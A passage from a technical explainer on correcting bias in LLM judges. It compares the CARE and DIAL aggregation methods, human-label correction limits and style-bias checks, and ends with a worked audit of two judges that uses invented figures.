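3. Treat the strongest shared factor as quality.
4. Combine the scores, giving more weight to judges that follow this factor closely.

A second version sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors should be unrelated, and estimates the hidden factors from how the groups' scores vary together. Neither version suits a two-judge panel, because two judges provide only one correlation.

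CARE's main weakness is its third step. If the judges' shared preference for markdown affects their scores more than their shared judgment of quality does, CARE will treat the markdown factor as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right factor when this might happen, so the method may need human labels where the shared bias is strongest.

The table shows how often each method matched the reference labels.

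| Dataset | Majority vote | Average score | CARE, score version | CARE, group version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (forum answers) | 62.6% | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

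The group version beat averaging on all six datasets, while the score version did worse than averaging on three. On Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to ordinary preference judging, the gain over averaging was only one to three points.

CARE's best-known result, a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote, comes from a different task, predicting scores in the UltraFeedback dataset. Compared with the average score, the reduction was 9%. UltraFeedback's reference scores come from GPT-4, as Acharya and colleagues note, so the result shows closer agreement with GPT-4, not with people.

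A more direct test of style bias added emojis or decorative formatting to answers without changing their meaning. This moved the judges' average score by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's score by 0.38, so CARE removed about a quarter of the effect. That may overstate its success, because any method whose scores vary less would also show a smaller shift.

These gains do not necessarily conflict with Kohli's finding that, with nine judges including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and a hypothetical one with independent errors. Zhao and colleagues measured improvement over simpler methods, using small open judges, and did not calculate what independent judges would have achieved. CARE could cut errors substantially and still leave most of that gap open. Running CARE on Kohli's verdicts would allow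 a direct comparison.

### Calibrating the judges to human comparisons

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines many model verdicts with a limited number of human ones to rank chatbots, not to correct verdicts on individual answers. It works out each judge's rating of every chatbot and, much as *BayesJudge* does, uses pairs shown in both orders to estimate and remove that judge's order effect. It then finds the consensus in the corrected ratings and fits it to the human comparisons.

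The simplest version multiplies the consensus ratings by a single number, chosen to match the human votes. This can stretch or shrink the gaps between chatbots, but it cannot move one chatbot past another without reversing the whole ranking. If every judge overrates the same long-winded chatbot, this version leaves it in the wrong place. The adaptive version lets the human comparisons change the consensus. It sets the weight given to the judges by estimating how well each possible weight would predict a human vote left out of the calculation.

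Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges on the Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM benchmarks. Its rankings remained stable when 95% of the comparisons used the same order, whereas a method that ignored order became much less accurate. On Chatbot Arena, ranking the 20 chatbots reliably from human votes alone took about 800 votes, and DIAL gave good rankings with fewer.

DIAL's advantage was modest with more human votes. A simpler method that also combined human votes with the judges' consensus improved on the human-only ranking by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's tau, and DIAL's adaptive version scored within 0.013 of that method. When Cai and colleagues limited the judges to 2,000 verdicts, extra human votes improved the adaptive version but barely changed the simplest version.

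According to the theory behind DIAL, a fixed consensus is worth using with 20 chatbots roughly as long as n × Δ is below 9, where n is the number of human comparisons and Δ is the prediction error (log loss) caused by errors in the consensus. If Δ is 0.01, human votes alone work better after about 900 comparisons.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

A developer who only needs an average win rate can correct it without knowing which bias caused the error. A method called prediction-powered inference has the judge evaluate many pairs and people label a random sample of them:

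corrected win rate = judge's win rate on unlabelled pairs − (judge's − people's win rate on labelled pairs)

This correction removes both shared and judge-specific biases relative to the human labels. The labelled sample limits its precision, and it has to be estimated separately for each chatbot because a judge may overrate one and underrate another.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated how many human labels such corrections can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, n human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. They proved that this is at most 2n when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model being evaluated, so such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

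The proof covers yes-or-no scores, randomly chosen labels and methods that are correct on average. The limit rises if judging is easier than doing the task. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could make each label worth up to four. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, GPT-4 never doubled the value of the labels on MT-Bench. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, judges giving yes-or-no scores doubled it only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

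In pairwise judging, the model's score is its win rate, so the guarantee covers only a model that wins at least as often as the judge agrees with people. The guarantee does not apply to two evenly matched chatbots, but the formula for the value of a label still does. If the judge's errors favour each chatbot equally often, the judge must agree with people on more than 85% of comparisons between them to save more than half of the human labels.

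### When people have the same taste

Human labels can show whether a style correction helps, as in two experiments by Xu and colleagues. In one part of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while the correct answer was longer only 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the human labels, raised agreement from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, where human scores rise with summary length, the method found 52% of the best summaries without a length correction and 43% with one.

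Xu and colleagues therefore recommend applying a correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. With ten or more labels, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in their tests. But even with 40 labels, it allowed only 59% of the corrections it should have.

The SummEval raters may have rewarded the extra information in longer summaries, or they may have liked length for its own sake. Calibrating a judge to their scores preserves either preference. A developer who wants to exclude layout needs labels from people who saw the answers without formatting. For length or tone, the developer can have people compare versions with the same content to see how much they share the judges' preference.

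### An audit of a two-judge study

Suppose judges J and K, from different companies, compare chatbots X and Y on 2,000 prompts. X uses much more markdown. Both judges prefer X, and a developer wants to know whether to trust that result. The numbers below are invented.

Judging every pair in both orders takes 8,000 judgments and reveals each judge's position bias, but it cannot detect a preference for certain formatting or tone.

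To test each judge on matched content, the developer prepares 200 pairs that differ only in markdown and 200 that differ only in politeness, and a person checks that no facts changed. Both judges see each pair in both orders, and people judge the same pairs. The scores run from −1 to +1, as in Soumik's markdown test. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is at most about 0.14. This step detects style bias and shows whether the judges share it, but only for the styles it tests.

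People choose the better answer in a random sample of 200 of the original pairs, without seeing the chatbots' names. To compare the judges' errors, the developer uses one verdict per judge on each pair, choosing the answer order at random and separately for each judge.

| | Judge J | Judge K | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slot wins in both orders | 14%, mostly first | 22%, mostly second | – |
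| Markdown score | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Politeness score | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Errors on the 200 labelled pairs | 40 | 46 | – |
| Errors favouring X / Y | 30 / 10 | 33 / 13 | – |
| X's win rate on the labelled pairs | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| X's win rate on the other 1,800 pairs | 61% | 62% | – |
| Corrected win rate | 51% | 52% | – |

The judges agree on 162 of the 200 labelled pairs, or 81%, and are both wrong on 24. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about nine. The error correlation is 0.44, which makes the two judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. This correlation can reveal shared mistakes but not their cause. Both judges mostly err in favour of X, the chatbot that uses more markdown, and the matched pairs show that both prefer markdown more strongly than people do. Formatting is therefore a likely cause, though X may have other features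 that both judges overrate.

After the correction, X's lead almost disappears. The margin of error is about 6 points for J and 7 for K, compared with 7 for the human labels alone, so thousands of model verdicts add very little precision. Because J's correlation with the human verdicts is about 0.61, even unlimited verdicts from J would make the 200 human labels only as precise as about 320.

The developer should report results for each judge, because the averages would show a politeness score of zero and hide two opposite biases. That matters if the developer later drops one of the judges. If J and X came from the same company and J's win rate needed a much larger adjustment than K's, self-preference would be the first thing to check. Here both win rates need a 10-point adjustment, so the human labels revealed a problem that adding K had not.
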